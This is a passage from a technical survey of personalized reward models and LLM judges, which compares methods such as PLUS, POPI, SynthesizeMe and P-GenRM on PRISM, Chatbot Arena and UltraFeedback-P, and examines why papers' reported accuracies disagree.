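More data per person might not help either. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, personal weights added nothing even on Community Alignment, which has roughly ten times as many choices per person as PRISM. That result applies only to tastes that a fixed direction in one reward model's embeddings can represent. A summary could describe other tastes, such as Ines's different tastes for cooking and history, but PLUS's scores on new users are no evidence that its summaries did so usefully.

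Some of the variety in PRISM may concern the rating scale rather than the responses. For example, one participant might rate everything between 60 and 70 while another uses the whole scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) gave each of 1,394 participants a personal slope and offset for converting a reward model's score into a rating from 0 to 100. This reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.58%, but pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.34% because stretching or shifting a person's scale doesn't change which response scores higher.

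Raj's unpersonalized reward model, with 7 billion parameters, also scored 64.0% on 278 new users, about 3 points more than a matched model with half a billion parameters. Using the larger model, with no information about the user, therefore raised accuracy on new users about as much as PLUS raised it on known users.

The small dataset probably explains part of the reversal. But the weak results of the oracle and the personal weights suggest that individual taste, at least in the forms researchers have tried, accounts for only a small part of what PRISM participants chose. A flexible summarizer trained on such data can easily learn details that are true only of its training users.

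### The summaries in other models' hands

Any language model can read a PLUS summary, so Nam and colleagues gave the summaries to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as LLM judges. Each judge read a PRISM prompt with two responses and predicted which response the user had preferred, once without the summary and once with it. The order of the responses was random but the same both times. Accuracy is in percent.

| Comparisons | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with summary | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with summary |
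|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known users, conversations about values | 65.7 | 77.25 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| Known users, controversial subjects | 52.2 | 73.0 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| New users | 65.9 | 72.1 | 74.35 | 74.35 |

GPT-4o improved in every row, by almost 21 points on controversial subjects. GPT-4.1 gained about 3 points on known users (a net nine or ten comparisons in each row) and nothing on new users.

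One possible explanation is that the summaries contain advice that fits most PRISM participants. The examples that Nam and colleagues chose to publish tend to praise detailed, factual and balanced answers. A judge that doesn't already favor such answers on controversial subjects would improve with almost anyone's summary. GPT-4.1, which scored 69.1% there without a summary, may have favored them from the start. One way to test this would be to give the judge a different user's summary. If GPT-4o did just as well, its gain would have little to do with the individual.

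GPT-4.1 scores 74.35% on new users with no information about them, which is also far above PLUS's own small reward model (59.7%) and the oracle (62.3%). The comparisons in the two tests may not be identical, but the gap suggests that on PRISM, a strong judge's general sense of quality improves accuracy more than giving a weak judge a summary does.

Nam and colleagues also used the summaries to write new responses. With a summary in the prompt, GPT-4o's responses beat its standard ones 72% of the time for new users, and GPT-4.1's did so 69% of the time. The oracle reward model judged these responses, not the participants. It predicted only 62.3% of new users' actual choices, so the win rates are weak evidence that people would prefer the personalized versions.

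### POPI: training the writer against a frozen reader

POPI trains a summarizer to write for a chatbot rather than a reward model. It derives a reward from the chatbot's probabilities, as FSPO does, but the chatbot's prompt contains a summary instead of raw comparisons. The reference copy of the chatbot gets no summary. A summary gets a higher reward if it shifts the chatbot toward the response the user chose and away from the rejected one. The summarizer writes eight summaries for each user, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The chatbot stays frozen during this stage but can be trained on the finished summaries in an optional second stage.

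PLUS failed with a fixed reader, but POPI succeeds with one on some data. This is probably because a chatbot can already follow a description of the user, while a reward model has to learn to. The table shows results with a frozen chatbot of 3 billion parameters and simulated users from Singh and colleagues' datasets. Length is in tokens, the word pieces that language models process, and accuracy is in percent. The score for the chatbot without user information is set at 50%.

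| Information about the user | Length on ELIX | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparisons | 3,175 | 56.12 | 51.08 | 53.06 |
| Untrained summary | 536 | 55.61 | 51.91 | 53.28 |
| POPI summary | 53 | 71.48 | 91.81 | 54.81 |

ELIX users want explanations at one of five educational levels, and Review users differ in the tone and length of the reviews they like. In both datasets, a single phrase can describe most of a user's preferences. For example, the trained summary for one ELIX user specified "child-centric language and simple definitions". Training helped much less for Roleplay users, who have elaborate personas. PLUS shows the same contrast between P-2, where one fact describes a user, and the more varied P-4 and PRISM. Training teaches a summarizer which distinctions recur across a population, so it helps most when there are few such distinctions.

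Brevity alone did not produce the gain. When Chen and colleagues prompted the untrained summarizer to be brief, its summaries averaged 79 tokens and scored 55.83% on ELIX, about the same as its long summaries.

Compressing users' information into a summary lowers performance when the chatbot that reads the summary is also trained. On AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions, a chatbot fine-tuned with the users' full information scored 74.60% on the mixed test set, compared with 71.12% for POPI with a fine-tuned chatbot. Chen and colleagues suspect that the summarizer learns to leave out details that the frozen chatbot can't use but a trained one could.

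They also tried training the two models alternately, as PLUS does, using 1-billion-parameter versions. The summaries grew to about 2,000 tokens, nine times their former length, and the two models drifted into a way of communicating that worked well only between them. With the chatbot trained alongside them, the summaries were about as accurate as ordinary POPI summaries (79.40% against 80.22%). With the original chatbot, their accuracy was only 57.79%, against 69.44% for ordinary POPI summaries. A GPT-4o judge preferred the original chatbot's responses with these summaries to its unpersonalized ones 17% of the time.

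PLUS's summaries stayed short and were still useful to GPT-4o, so joint training doesn't always end this way. The word limit in PLUS's prompt may have helped, since POPI's training objective includes no penalty for length. But a developer who trains the two models together should also test the summaries on a model that wasn't part of that training, because the problem won't show up in the accuracy of the reader that was.

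### BLUE: a text profile scored by an embedding model

*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BLUE, which connects written profiles with vectors. A language model writes a profile of a shopper, and a frozen embedding model turns the text into a vector. The profile gets a reward if its vector is closer to the item the shopper chose next than to other items, and if that item is closer to this shopper's vector than to other shoppers' vectors. It gets a further reward if the language model can pick the next item from a list after reading the profile.

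Tan and colleagues tested BLUE on Amazon product reviews and Google reviews of local places, not on comparisons between chatbot responses. Every user had at least 20 past interactions. After training on clothing purchases alone, the system ranked 100 books for each book buyer, including the one that person chose next. That book ranked in the top ten for 46.6% of buyers with a BLUE profile, 39.8% with an untrained profile and 25.6% with the full purchase history. Adding the ten most recent purchases to the BLUE profile raised its figure to 51.6%.

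A language model predicted a book buyer's star ratings more accurately from the full history than from the BLUE profile alone, with average errors of 0.86 and 1.54 stars. The history includes the person's past ratings, while the rewards for the profile depend only on which item comes next, so training doesn't encourage the summarizer to record how generously someone rates.

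## Personas and selected examples for real users: SynthesizeMe

PLUS and POPI use thousands of other people's choices to learn what a summary should include. SynthesizeMe (Ryan et al., 2025) trains no summarizer. A ready-made language model suggests possible reasons for each of a person's choices, and the method tests these reasons on further choices by the same person. It then produces a prompt containing a written persona and worked examples, which any LLM judge can use. Ryan and colleagues also tested the persona and the examples separately on real people's choices, so the two can be compared directly.

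### Guessing reasons and testing the guesses

SynthesizeMe sets aside some of the user's past comparisons for validation and builds the prompt from the rest:

1. The language model reads one of the user's questions and both responses, but not the label. It proposes one to three hypotheses about what the person might like and predicts their choice. If the prediction is wrong, the method discards the reasoning. It does this for ten random subsets of the comparisons, tries each surviving set of reasoned examples as a prompt, and keeps the set that predicts the validation comparisons best.
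2. From this reasoning and the choices it explains, the model writes a persona in a single call.
3. The model works through the comparisons again, this time with the persona in its prompt. The method again makes ten sets of examples and keeps the one that does best on the validation comparisons.

The finished prompt contains the persona and the selected examples, each with the model's reasoning. It can also include up to four examples without reasoning.

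A reason can predict a choice correctly and still be wrong. Every possible reason for Ines's choice about rice predicts that choice, so any of them would pass validation. To distinguish a taste for directness from a dislike of greetings, validation would need to include a comparison in which the direct answer also opens with a greeting.

In step 1 the model has no information about Ines, so it will tend to predict what most people would choose. If it predicts that people will like the explanation of tannins, it gets her coffee comparison wrong, and the filter discards its reasoning about the choice that most distinguishes her from other users. Step 3 can recover this comparison, but only if the persona already suggests the choice she made.

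Validation is weak for users with few choices. The method uses half of a user's comparisons to build the prompt, a fifth for validation and the rest for the final test, so someone with seven comparisons has only one or two for validation. With two validation comparisons, the best of ten sets would get both right 94% of the time even if the judge's predictions were coin flips. With four, it would get all of them right 48% of the time.

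Step 2 depends on the instruction for writing personas. To choose it, Ryan and colleagues used an automatic prompt optimizer. The optimizer wrote 20 candidate instructions and 20 sets of sample personas, then searched for the combination that most improved a judge's accuracy on a separate group of users. They ran the optimizer only on PRISM and used the resulting instruction on Chatbot Arena too. SynthesizeMe learns from other people's choices only during this search.

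### PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues filtered the data for PersonalRewardBench in three stages. The table gives the number of comparisons left after each stage, with the number of users in brackets.

| Stage | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five comparisons | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Questions on which tastes could differ | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
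| Pairs on which LLM judges disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (723) |

The median user has 7 comparisons in the Chatbot Arena part and 22 in the PRISM part. In the second filtering stage, GPT-4o-mini removed requests such as sorting a list of numbers. Its decisions matched Ryan and colleagues' own labels 83% of the time. In the third stage, five language models judged every pair of responses in both orders, and Ryan and colleagues dropped the pairs on which all five agreed. One response in such a pair is usually plainly bad.

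The last filter makes the benchmark especially hard for LLM judges. It removed the pairs that all five models got right, and one of those models, Llama-3.3-70B, is also the largest judge in the main experiment. Llama's accuracy on the remaining pairs is therefore low partly because of the filter. For the same reason, scores on this benchmark can't be compared directly with scores on the full PRISM data.

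Half of the users form the test group, 89 from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM. Their test comparisons come from their latest conversations.

### Persona against examples

Ryan and colleagues gave different parts of the SynthesizeMe prompt to Llama judges of three sizes. The "memory" row shows results for a simpler written summary, modeled on ChatGPT's memory feature, in which a language model notes one to five insights about the user after each interaction. In the last two rows, the smaller judges wrote personas with an instruction optimized for the 70B model. Accuracy is in percent.

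| Information about the user | Arena 3B | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.23 | 53.70 | 56.69 | 51.65 | 52.80 | 54.35 |
| Demographics | – | – | – | 54.95 | 54.06 | 53.89 |
| Memory | 52.29 | 58.10 | 57.57 | 50.86 | 54.17 | 54.20 |
| Persona | 50.88 | 57.39 | 53.70 | 51.12 | 53.66 | 53.84 |
| Examples | 53.17 | 55.11 | 61.97 | 51.70 | 54.93 | 57.76 |
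| Persona and examples | 52.46 | 57.92 | 61.97 | 51.52 | 53.30 | 56.99 |
| Persona, 70B instruction | 54.75 | 59.15 | – | 52.21 | 54.95 | – |
| Persona and examples, 70B instruction | 54.75 | 61.62 | – | 52.09 | 55.24 | – |

With the 70B judge, the whole gain comes from the examples. They raised accuracy by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM, while the persona alone lowered it on both. Adding the persona to the examples did not change accuracy on Chatbot Arena and lowered it by 0.8 points on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues report in their abstract a 4.4% gain on Chatbot Arena for the full method. This is the gain over the memory baseline with the 70B judge, and the examples alone beat that baseline by the same amount.

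On Chatbot Arena, the 8B judge scored 57.39% with the persona, 55.11% with the examples, and 61.62% with both and the better instruction. On PRISM, it did better with the examples than with the persona. A smaller model may be less able to infer a user's preferences from examples and so benefit more from a written description, but the persona's advantage on one dataset is weak evidence for this.

Ryan and colleagues write that the best SynthesizeMe setup includes examples in all six settings, but with the 3B judge on PRISM, the persona alone scored 52.21% and the persona with examples scored 52.09%. On Chatbot Arena the two tied at 54.75%. A plain list of demographic facts also beat every version of SynthesizeMe on PRISM with that judge.

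Many of these differences are small given the amount of data. The 95% intervals are about ±4 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1.25 points on PRISM. On Chatbot Arena, even the 70B judge's interval with examples overlaps its interval with no user information, though it lies just above its interval with the persona. On PRISM, the 70B judge's interval with examples lies above both of the others.

The intervals for the judges may also be too narrow. The Chatbot Arena percentages are consistent with a test set of 284 comparisons, each judged twice, presumably once in each order. Two verdicts on the same pair are not independent, so the true margin of error is probably closer to 6 points. The 5.3-point gain from the examples would amount to 15 comparisons. But all setups used the same comparisons, so a paired test of the differences could be more sensitive than checking whether the intervals overlap.

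The method selects these examples for their effect on validation comparisons and attaches to each a written guess about why the user chose as they did. The results therefore compare a general description of the user with selected, annotated examples rather than a raw history. On Chatbot Arena, selection can't explain much of the gain, because most users have only one or two comparisons to select from. Most of the gain must come from the attached reasoning or the examples themselves.

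He and colleagues tested annotators' stated reasons instead of guessed ones. The annotators watched replays of their own work and explained their choices aloud, and four LLM judges then predicted whether an annotator would prefer response A, response B or neither. With labels alone, the judges averaged 48.9% on harmlessness and 50.1% on helpfulness. Adding the annotator's own reasons raised this to 50.5% and 53.7%. Examples from a different annotator did worse than the annotator's own, by 2.8 and 4.4 points, so the examples contained some information about the individual. They didn't contain much, since the method did not reliably beat always guessing the annotator's most frequent answer.

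### Why the personas add so little

PRISM participants wrote a few sentences about what they wanted from a language model, and Ryan and colleagues used these statements to check the personas. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched its user's statement. It found a match for 56.1% of the 70B model's personas and 50.2% of the 8B model's. When Ryan and colleagues paired personas with random users' statements, the match rate was still about 46–47% for both models.

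Most personas describe common preferences. When Ryan and colleagues grouped the Chatbot Arena personas by theme, the largest groups were analytical depth (93 personas), structured information (82), curiosity about learning (79) and accuracy (73). Only eight personas mentioned humor. Such personas add little for a judge that already favors accurate, well-organized answers, as may have happened with GPT-4.1 and the PLUS summaries. An example can preserve an unusual preference that a general description leaves out.

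SynthesizeMe also helped judges from other model families, though usually by a few points at most. With the full prompt, Qwen, GPT and Gemini judges improved in 12 of 14 tests. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, rose from 59.86% to 61.80% on Chatbot Arena and from 56.07% to 58.90% on PRISM.

The two exceptions were the strongest judges on Chatbot Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 68.13% to 66.37% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.25% to 66.73%, though both gained more than a point on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have tuned these models on the public Chatbot Arena data, which would give them an advantage without any persona. But they ran the Gemini tests only once, and drops of this size could be due to chance.

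### An unpersonalized reward model beats the judges

The best unpersonalized model in the study was far more accurate than any of the judges. Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models as ordinary reward models on Chatbot Arena and PRISM comparisons, without information about who made each choice. The table compares these models with the vector methods VPL and PAL and with Group Preference Optimization (GPO). Ryan and colleagues lacked the hardware to run VPL and PAL at 70B.

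| Method | Arena 3B | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 53.87 | 56.69 | 58.10 | 55.26 | 56.48 | 55.65 |
| VPL | 56.69 | 54.93 | – | 58.26 | 58.23 | – |
| PAL | 60.56 | 56.69 | – | 56.81 | 54.23 | – |
| Fine-tuned, unpersonalized | 69.01 | 68.31 | 71.48 | 61.66 | 64.29 | 63.50 |
| Fine-tuned, with personas | 69.01 | 67.25 | 72.18 | 61.53 | 63.11 | 64.03 |
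| Fine-tuned, with personas and examples | 66.55 | 69.72 | 72.18 | 61.24 | 62.74 | 63.44 |

At 70B parameters, the unpersonalized model scored 9.5 points higher than the best SynthesizeMe judge on Chatbot Arena and 5.7 points higher on PRISM. Even the 3B version beat every judge in the main experiment and every earlier personalized method.

The comparison is uneven because the unpersonalized model had much more training data. It needs no context set, so it could train on the unfiltered data, which had 23,025 training entries from Chatbot Arena and 43,532 from PRISM. These entries excluded only the test users' final comparisons, so the model also trained on those users' earlier choices, but it received no information about who made them. The personalized methods had to train on users who passed the filters, which left 23 training users for Chatbot Arena. At the benchmark's average of about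 ten comparisons per person, they supply around 230 comparisons, a hundredth of the unpersonalized model's Chatbot Arena data.

The benchmark's last filter also favors the fine-tuned model over the judges, since it removed pairs that were easy for prompted judges. In practice, a developer would still face the same trade-off between collecting ordinary comparisons from many users and collecting long histories from each user. The ordinary comparisons are much easier to collect, and they helped more in this test.

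Adding SynthesizeMe prompts to the fine-tuned model had almost no effect. In the best result, 72.18% on Chatbot Arena, the model got two more comparisons right than it did without personas. In three of the six settings, neither personalized version beat the plain model. One reason may be that the model had little chance to learn how to use a persona. Only 4,169 of the 23,025 Chatbot Arena training entries came with a SynthesizeMe prompt, because the other users had made too few choices to build one. But on PRISM, 25,878 of 43,532 entries had one, and the gain was no larger.

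An experiment with real people suggests the same conclusion. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to chat with four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model. Another had the participant's demographics in its prompt, and in some cases also a profile that GPT-4o had written from their earlier conversations, ratings and stated wishes. The last two were Llama models fine-tuned on PRISM, one on everyone's pooled preferences and one with an additional learned embedding for each participant.

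Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the prompted one, and preferred the personalized fine-tuned model only slightly to the pooled one. It made little difference whether the prompt contained the written profile or only demographics. The study tested chat responses rather than predicted choices. Part of the fine-tuned models' advantage may also come from something other than a better fit to users' tastes, because Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the models wordier, more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user, all of which people reward in short tests.

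### Criteria for each question: P-GenRM

A persona written in advance has to cover every question the user might ask. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, instead have the reward model write a new persona and a new set of scoring criteria each time. The model reads three of the user's past comparisons together with the new question and its two responses, and then:

1. describes what this user probably wants in the current situation;
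2. lists scoring criteria, with weights that add up to 100%;
3. gives each response a mark from 1 to 10 on every criterion and computes the weighted average.

Suppose Ines asks how to freeze soup. The model might give brevity a weight of 50%, clear steps 30% and food safety 20%. A short response with marks of 9, 8 and 7 on these criteria scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.3, and a long one with marks of 4, 7 and 9 scores 5.9. If she asks why the Roman Republic fell, the model can put most of the weight on explaining causes and little on brevity. A fixed persona could also state both preferences, but its writer would have to anticipate that her preferences differ between cooking and history questions.

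Training has three stages. The model first learns to imitate evaluations by OpenAI's o3 that passed a filter. Reinforcement learning then gives it 1 point for scoring the user's chosen response higher, plus up to half a point for criteria that cover preferences the user stated or another model inferred. The last stage adds more and more difficult pairs. This training lets the model work from a user's past choices alone, without stated preferences.

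Zhang and colleagues tested it on PersonalRewardBench. The first four rows of the table are prompted Llama-3.1 judges. The "adaptive persona" judge writes a persona and criteria for each question but has had no special training. Accuracy is in percent.

| Method | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 56.37 | 57.02 | 52.04 | 54.02 |
| Raw history | 58.53 | 58.65 | 56.24 | 57.11 |
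| SynthesizeMe (fixed persona and selected examples) | 61.07 | 63.14 | 54.70 | 58.19 |
| Adaptive persona | 62.20 | 65.55 | 58.33 | 61.61 |
| Fine-tuned, unpersonalized | 67.21 | 71.12 | 63.27 | 63.44 |
| P-GenRM | 72.68 | 73.42 | 65.32 | 66.21 |

The raw-history row provides a comparison missing from Ryan and colleagues' experiment. Past choices with no selection, reasoning or persona helped in all four columns. SynthesizeMe added a further 2.5 and 4.5 points with the two judges on Chatbot Arena. On PRISM it added one point with the 70B judge, but raw history did better by 1.5 points with the 8B judge. Processing the history therefore doesn't always improve on using it raw, at least with a small judge.

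The adaptive persona beat SynthesizeMe in every column, and also with o3 as the judge, where it scored 69.14% on Chatbot Arena and 63.87% on PRISM, compared with 67.73% and 58.49% for SynthesizeMe. But the two methods may not have had the same information. Zhang and colleagues' prompt for the adaptive persona has room for the user's requested response style and ratings of what mattered in each past choice. PRISM participants supplied this information, but Chatbot Arena voters did not. With o3, the adaptive persona led by 5.4 points on PRISM but only 1.4 on Chatbot Arena, as one would expect if the extra information explained much of its lead.

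In an earlier test by Zhang and colleagues on a sample of PRISM, o3 scored 62.42% with no information about the user, 64.02% after inferring a persona, and 64.24% with the user's stated style requirements. The persona was therefore nearly as useful as asking people what they wanted. Combining a persona, the stated requirements and the user's own ratings of different qualities raised the score to 66.17%.

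P-GenRM beat the fine-tuned unpersonalized model in all four comparisons, which SynthesizeMe's judges never did. On PRISM, it led by 2.1 points at 8B and 2.8 at 70B, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference. On Chatbot Arena, it led by 5.5 points at 8B, which is close to two standard errors, and by 2.3 points at 70B, which is within one.

Some of this lead could come from better general judgment. P-GenRM learned from o3, a much stronger model, and it reasons before it scores, while the unpersonalized model gives a score directly. A P-GenRM trained the same way but without user history would separate this effect from that of personalization. In the nearest available test, Zhang and colleagues sorted users into 50 groups by their inferred preferences and had the 8B model score responses using the histories of eight similar users instead of the user's own.

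With those borrowed histories, accuracy was 66.90% on Chatbot Arena and 57.65% on PRISM, compared with 72.68% and 65.32% with the user's own history, so the model does use individual information. But even with other people's histories, it scored well above the untrained judge, which suggests that a large part of its improvement has little to do with the individual. The borrowed histories still carry some information about the user, because the system picks similar people based on the user's own choices.

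Accuracy was highest, at 75.92% and 68.06%, when the model wrote 16 evaluations from the user's history and added scores based on eight similar users. Most of the gain came from repeated sampling, since 32 evaluations from the user's history alone reached 75.59% and 67.65%. With 16 similar users instead of eight, accuracy fell to 72.59% and 64.61%, probably because the additional users were less similar.

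Zhang and colleagues also report that P-GenRM outperformed larger models on LaMP-QA, a set of Stack Exchange questions with notes on what each asker wanted. Each reward model ranked six chatbots in three subject areas. P-GenRM's rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a far larger model. With six chatbots, correlations change in steps of 0.057, so the lead of 0.019 equals a single step in one subject area, averaged over three.

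### Newer judges

Stronger judges could make personas more or less useful. They may make better use of a user's history, or they may already predict general preferences well enough that a persona adds nothing, as perhaps happened with Gemini 2.5 on Chatbot Arena. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, all older than the best models of late 2026. The models judged personalized comparisons without any information about the user, so the results show how well general judgment works, but not what a persona or examples would add.

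Ma and colleagues took 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA. For each one, a language model wrote a response that met the asker's particular needs and another that deliberately avoided them. Gemini 3 Flash picked the response that met the asker's needs 72–76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 67–74% and GPT-5.1 65–71%, depending on the subject. When Gemini 3 Flash was given a list of those needs, it reached 98–99%.

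These pairs are cleaner than real choices. Nobody chose between the responses, and the oracle's near-perfect score is far above the 60–70% that oracles reach on UltraFeedback-P and PRISM. The judges also had clues other than personal taste. Human raters gave the rejected responses 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and the chosen ones 4.9 or more. After training on similar pairs, a classifier that counted only function words, such as "the" and "of", identified the chosen response 61–65% of the time.

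Ma and colleagues tested older and smaller reward models with ten of the user's past questions. Pasting these into the prompt lowered accuracy. When a separate trained model first turned them into criteria for the current question, accuracy recovered and often rose above the score without any history. This agrees with P-GenRM's results and suggests that a reward model uses a history better when its implications for the current question are first worked out in a separate step.

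They also tested a reward model labeled SynthesizeMe, and adding the persona lowered its accuracy in five of six tests. That version summarizes the questions people asked instead of the choices they made, and it leaves out the tested reasoning and selected examples, so the result is weak evidence about Ryan and colleagues' method. The result is consistent with Nam and colleagues' decision to keep the topics of past conversations out of their summaries.

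## Accuracy compared, and why papers disagree

In 2026, three groups tested personalized reward models on UltraFeedback-P-2, whose simulated users value either helpfulness or honesty. The table compares their results, in percent. PLUS uses written summaries, VPL and SPL infer a user vector, and MRM fits a few weights for each user. In-Place TTT is a form of test-time training designed for predicting text. A dash means the group did not report that method.

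| Method | Nam and colleagues, Qwen 0.5B | Kim and Kim, Llama 3B | Wang and colleagues, Qwen 0.5B | Wang and colleagues, Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalized baseline | 58.12 | 62.25 | 49.88 | 49.92 |
| Raw in-context examples | 59.62 | – | 53.33 | 51.88 |
| PLUS | 69.40 | – | 51.76 | 51.36 |
| VPL | 58.37 | 62.37 | 50.16 | 50.24 |
| SPL | – | 63.28 | 52.68 | 50.60 |
| Group Preference Optimization (GPO) | – | – | 50.52 | 50.76 |
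| MRM | – | – | 69.55 | 70.71 |
| In-Place TTT | – | – | 50.32 | 50.28 |
| P-TTT | – | – | 75.40 | 74.48 |

With the same half-billion-parameter reward model, PLUS scores 69.40% in one column and 51.76% in another. The unpersonalized baselines differ by 12 points, more than most of the methods gain over them.

### Three datasets with one name

All three groups started from Poddar and colleagues' design, but they built different datasets.

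| | Nam and colleagues | Kim and Kim | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons | 10,000 | 55,636 | 7,516 |
| Test comparisons | 2,000 | 6,042 | 832 |
| Context comparisons per case | 2 to 4 | up to 8 | 4 |
| Pool that supplies the context | not stated | 16 | 100 |
| Pairs on which both types agree | removed | apparently kept | apparently removed |

The baseline's scores suggest that Wang and colleagues' version is strict enough to hold any unpersonalized model to about 50%. This would happen if each test pair appeared twice, once for each type of user, with opposite labels. An unpersonalized model gives the same answer both times, so it would be right exactly once, however good its judgment. If it gave both responses the same score, it would be counted wrong both times, which would lower the total slightly. The Qwen baseline fits this pattern, averaging 415 correct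 answers out of 832 and varying by about one answer between runs. If the 832 comparisons were unrelated, a model that guessed would typically land about 14 answers, or 1.7 points, away from 50%.

On such a test, every point above 50% comes from information about the user. P-TTT's score of 75.40% means it correctly gave the two types different answers on about half of the pairs, after subtracting the pairs where it got both wrong. The same calculation gives 7% for raw examples and 4% for PLUS.

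Kim and Kim don't describe filtering for comparisons on which user types disagree. Their P-4 data have twice as many user types as their P-2 data and exactly twice as many samples, whereas such a filter would normally keep different pairs for four types than for two. If the two types are equally common, the baseline gets half of the disputed comparisons right. To reach 62.25% accuracy overall, at least 24% of the test comparisons must be undisputed, and more if the baseline makes mistakes on those. Knowing the user's type adds little on undisputed comparisons.

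Nam and colleagues removed pairs on which all users agreed, but their baseline still scored 58.12%, which would be impossible if the remaining pairs were perfectly matched. Ties may explain this, because GPT-4's ratings are whole numbers and two responses often have equal honesty ratings but different helpfulness ratings. Only one type of user then has a preference, and a model can learn it without knowing who is asking. One type may also have supplied more of the comparisons. The choice of language model explains little of the difference from Kim and Kim's 62.25%, since Nam and colleagues' baseline scored 57.40% with Llama-3.2-3B, which Kim and Kim also used.

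### Gains over each paper's own baseline

Subtracting each baseline removes much of the disagreement. The gains are in percentage points.

| Method | Nam and colleagues | Kim and Kim | Wang and colleagues, Qwen | Wang and colleagues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw in-context examples | 1.50 | – | 3.45 | 1.96 |
| VPL | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| SPL | – | 1.03 | 2.80 | 0.68 |
| PLUS | 11.28 | – | 1.88 | 1.44 |

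Across the papers, VPL gains almost nothing, and raw examples and SPL gain a few points at most. PLUS is the only method whose results still conflict.

The agreement on VPL is surprising, because VPL reached 74.75% in Poddar and colleagues' 2024 experiment. Their data closely resembled Wang and colleagues': the baseline was at chance, there were about 4,000 pairs per type, and the context came from a pool of 100 questions. Unfamiliarity with the method is also unlikely to explain VPL's low score in Nam and colleagues' tests, since two of VPL's original authors worked on PLUS.

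The number of context sets paired with each target could matter a great deal. Poddar and colleagues used several per target. Wang and colleagues have 3,758 training cases per type, so they seem to have drawn only one context set for each target. With only one set per target, VPL, SPL, GPO and PLUS could memorize which answer goes with which set of questions, as the raw-example models may have done. MRM and P-TTT are less prone to this, because the label sets the direction of each update. If this is right, part of P-TTT's lead comes from how the researchers assembled the training data. Repeating the experiment with several context sets per target would show how large that part is.

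The papers may disagree about PLUS for several reasons. PLUS gained 1.88 points in Wang and colleagues' test, about as much as untrained summaries gained in Nam and colleagues' (1.78 points), which suggests that the summarizer learned little from its training. Nam and colleagues warn that this training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. They suggest making more than one pass through the data, or first training the reward model on summaries from the untrained summarizer.

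The second suggestion may matter most on matched pairs, where the reward model can't learn anything until the summaries distinguish the users, and the summarizer gets no useful reward until the reward model responds to the summaries. In Nam and colleagues' data, the reward model can begin by learning which responses are generally better. Wang and colleagues also don't state the size of their summarizer; the original had 3 billion parameters. Nobody has tested these explanations by running PLUS on both datasets with the same settings.

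### The home advantage

On every version of UltraFeedback-P, the best method is the one proposed in the paper reporting the results. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers publish methods that work on the data they chose, and they know best how to tune their own.

Tuning was uneven. Nam and colleagues tried two learning rates and three batch sizes for the baseline, VPL, distributional preference learning and the oracle, but don't list raw examples among the methods they tuned this way. Wang and colleagues used the original authors' code and tuning advice, but don't list the settings they tried.

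Kim and Kim compared the methods at a setting where VPL was relatively stable. For SPL, they also tried several strengths of the swap penalty and three depths of the flow. On P-4, a penalty ten times smaller would have reduced SPL's accuracy from 61.56% to 59.74%, a drop equal to two fifths of its lead over the baseline. They list only training and evaluation data, so they probably chose these settings by evaluation score, which would make SPL look slightly better than it is.

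These are Wang and colleagues' results on the other two datasets, in percent.

| Method | P-4, Qwen | P-4, Llama | PersonalLLM, Qwen | PersonalLLM, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalized baseline | 58.35 | 58.47 | 48.83 | 49.97 |
| Raw in-context examples | 60.46 | 60.08 | 51.05 | 56.02 |
| PLUS | 58.86 | 58.67 | 50.65 | 50.80 |
| VPL | 57.73 | 58.57 | 50.07 | 50.02 |
| SPL | 58.80 | 59.20 | 50.18 | 50.13 |
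| GPO | 55.44 | 56.57 | 50.25 | 50.10 |
| MRM | 59.40 | 62.29 | 58.23 | 57.40 |
| In-Place TTT | 52.73 | 52.77 | 50.07 | 49.52 |
| P-TTT | 64.00 | 64.60 | 61.27 | 62.50 |

On P-4, SPL gained 4.5 points over the baseline in Kim and Kim's paper and less than one point here. PLUS's gain shrank from 8.6 points to half a point or less. MRM's gain was larger than in its own paper, at about 20 points on P-2 compared with about one point on PRISM and TL;DR. Those earlier tests used real people, whose choices differ much less than those of two opposite simulated types.

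The form of the user information doesn't predict the ranking. MRM, P-TTT, VPL and SPL all store a user's choices as a fixed set of numbers, but MRM and P-TTT have the highest scores on P-2 while VPL and SPL are close to the baseline, so how a method computes the numbers matters more here than whether it uses them.

PersonalLLM, like UltraFeedback-P-2, refers to different sets of pairs in different papers. The unpersonalized baseline scores 49–50% in this table but 86.4% in the LoRe paper, which used extreme pairs on which users tend to agree. Wang and colleagues' baseline can be at chance only if their pairs divide the simulated users about evenly.

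### Eight methods under one protocol

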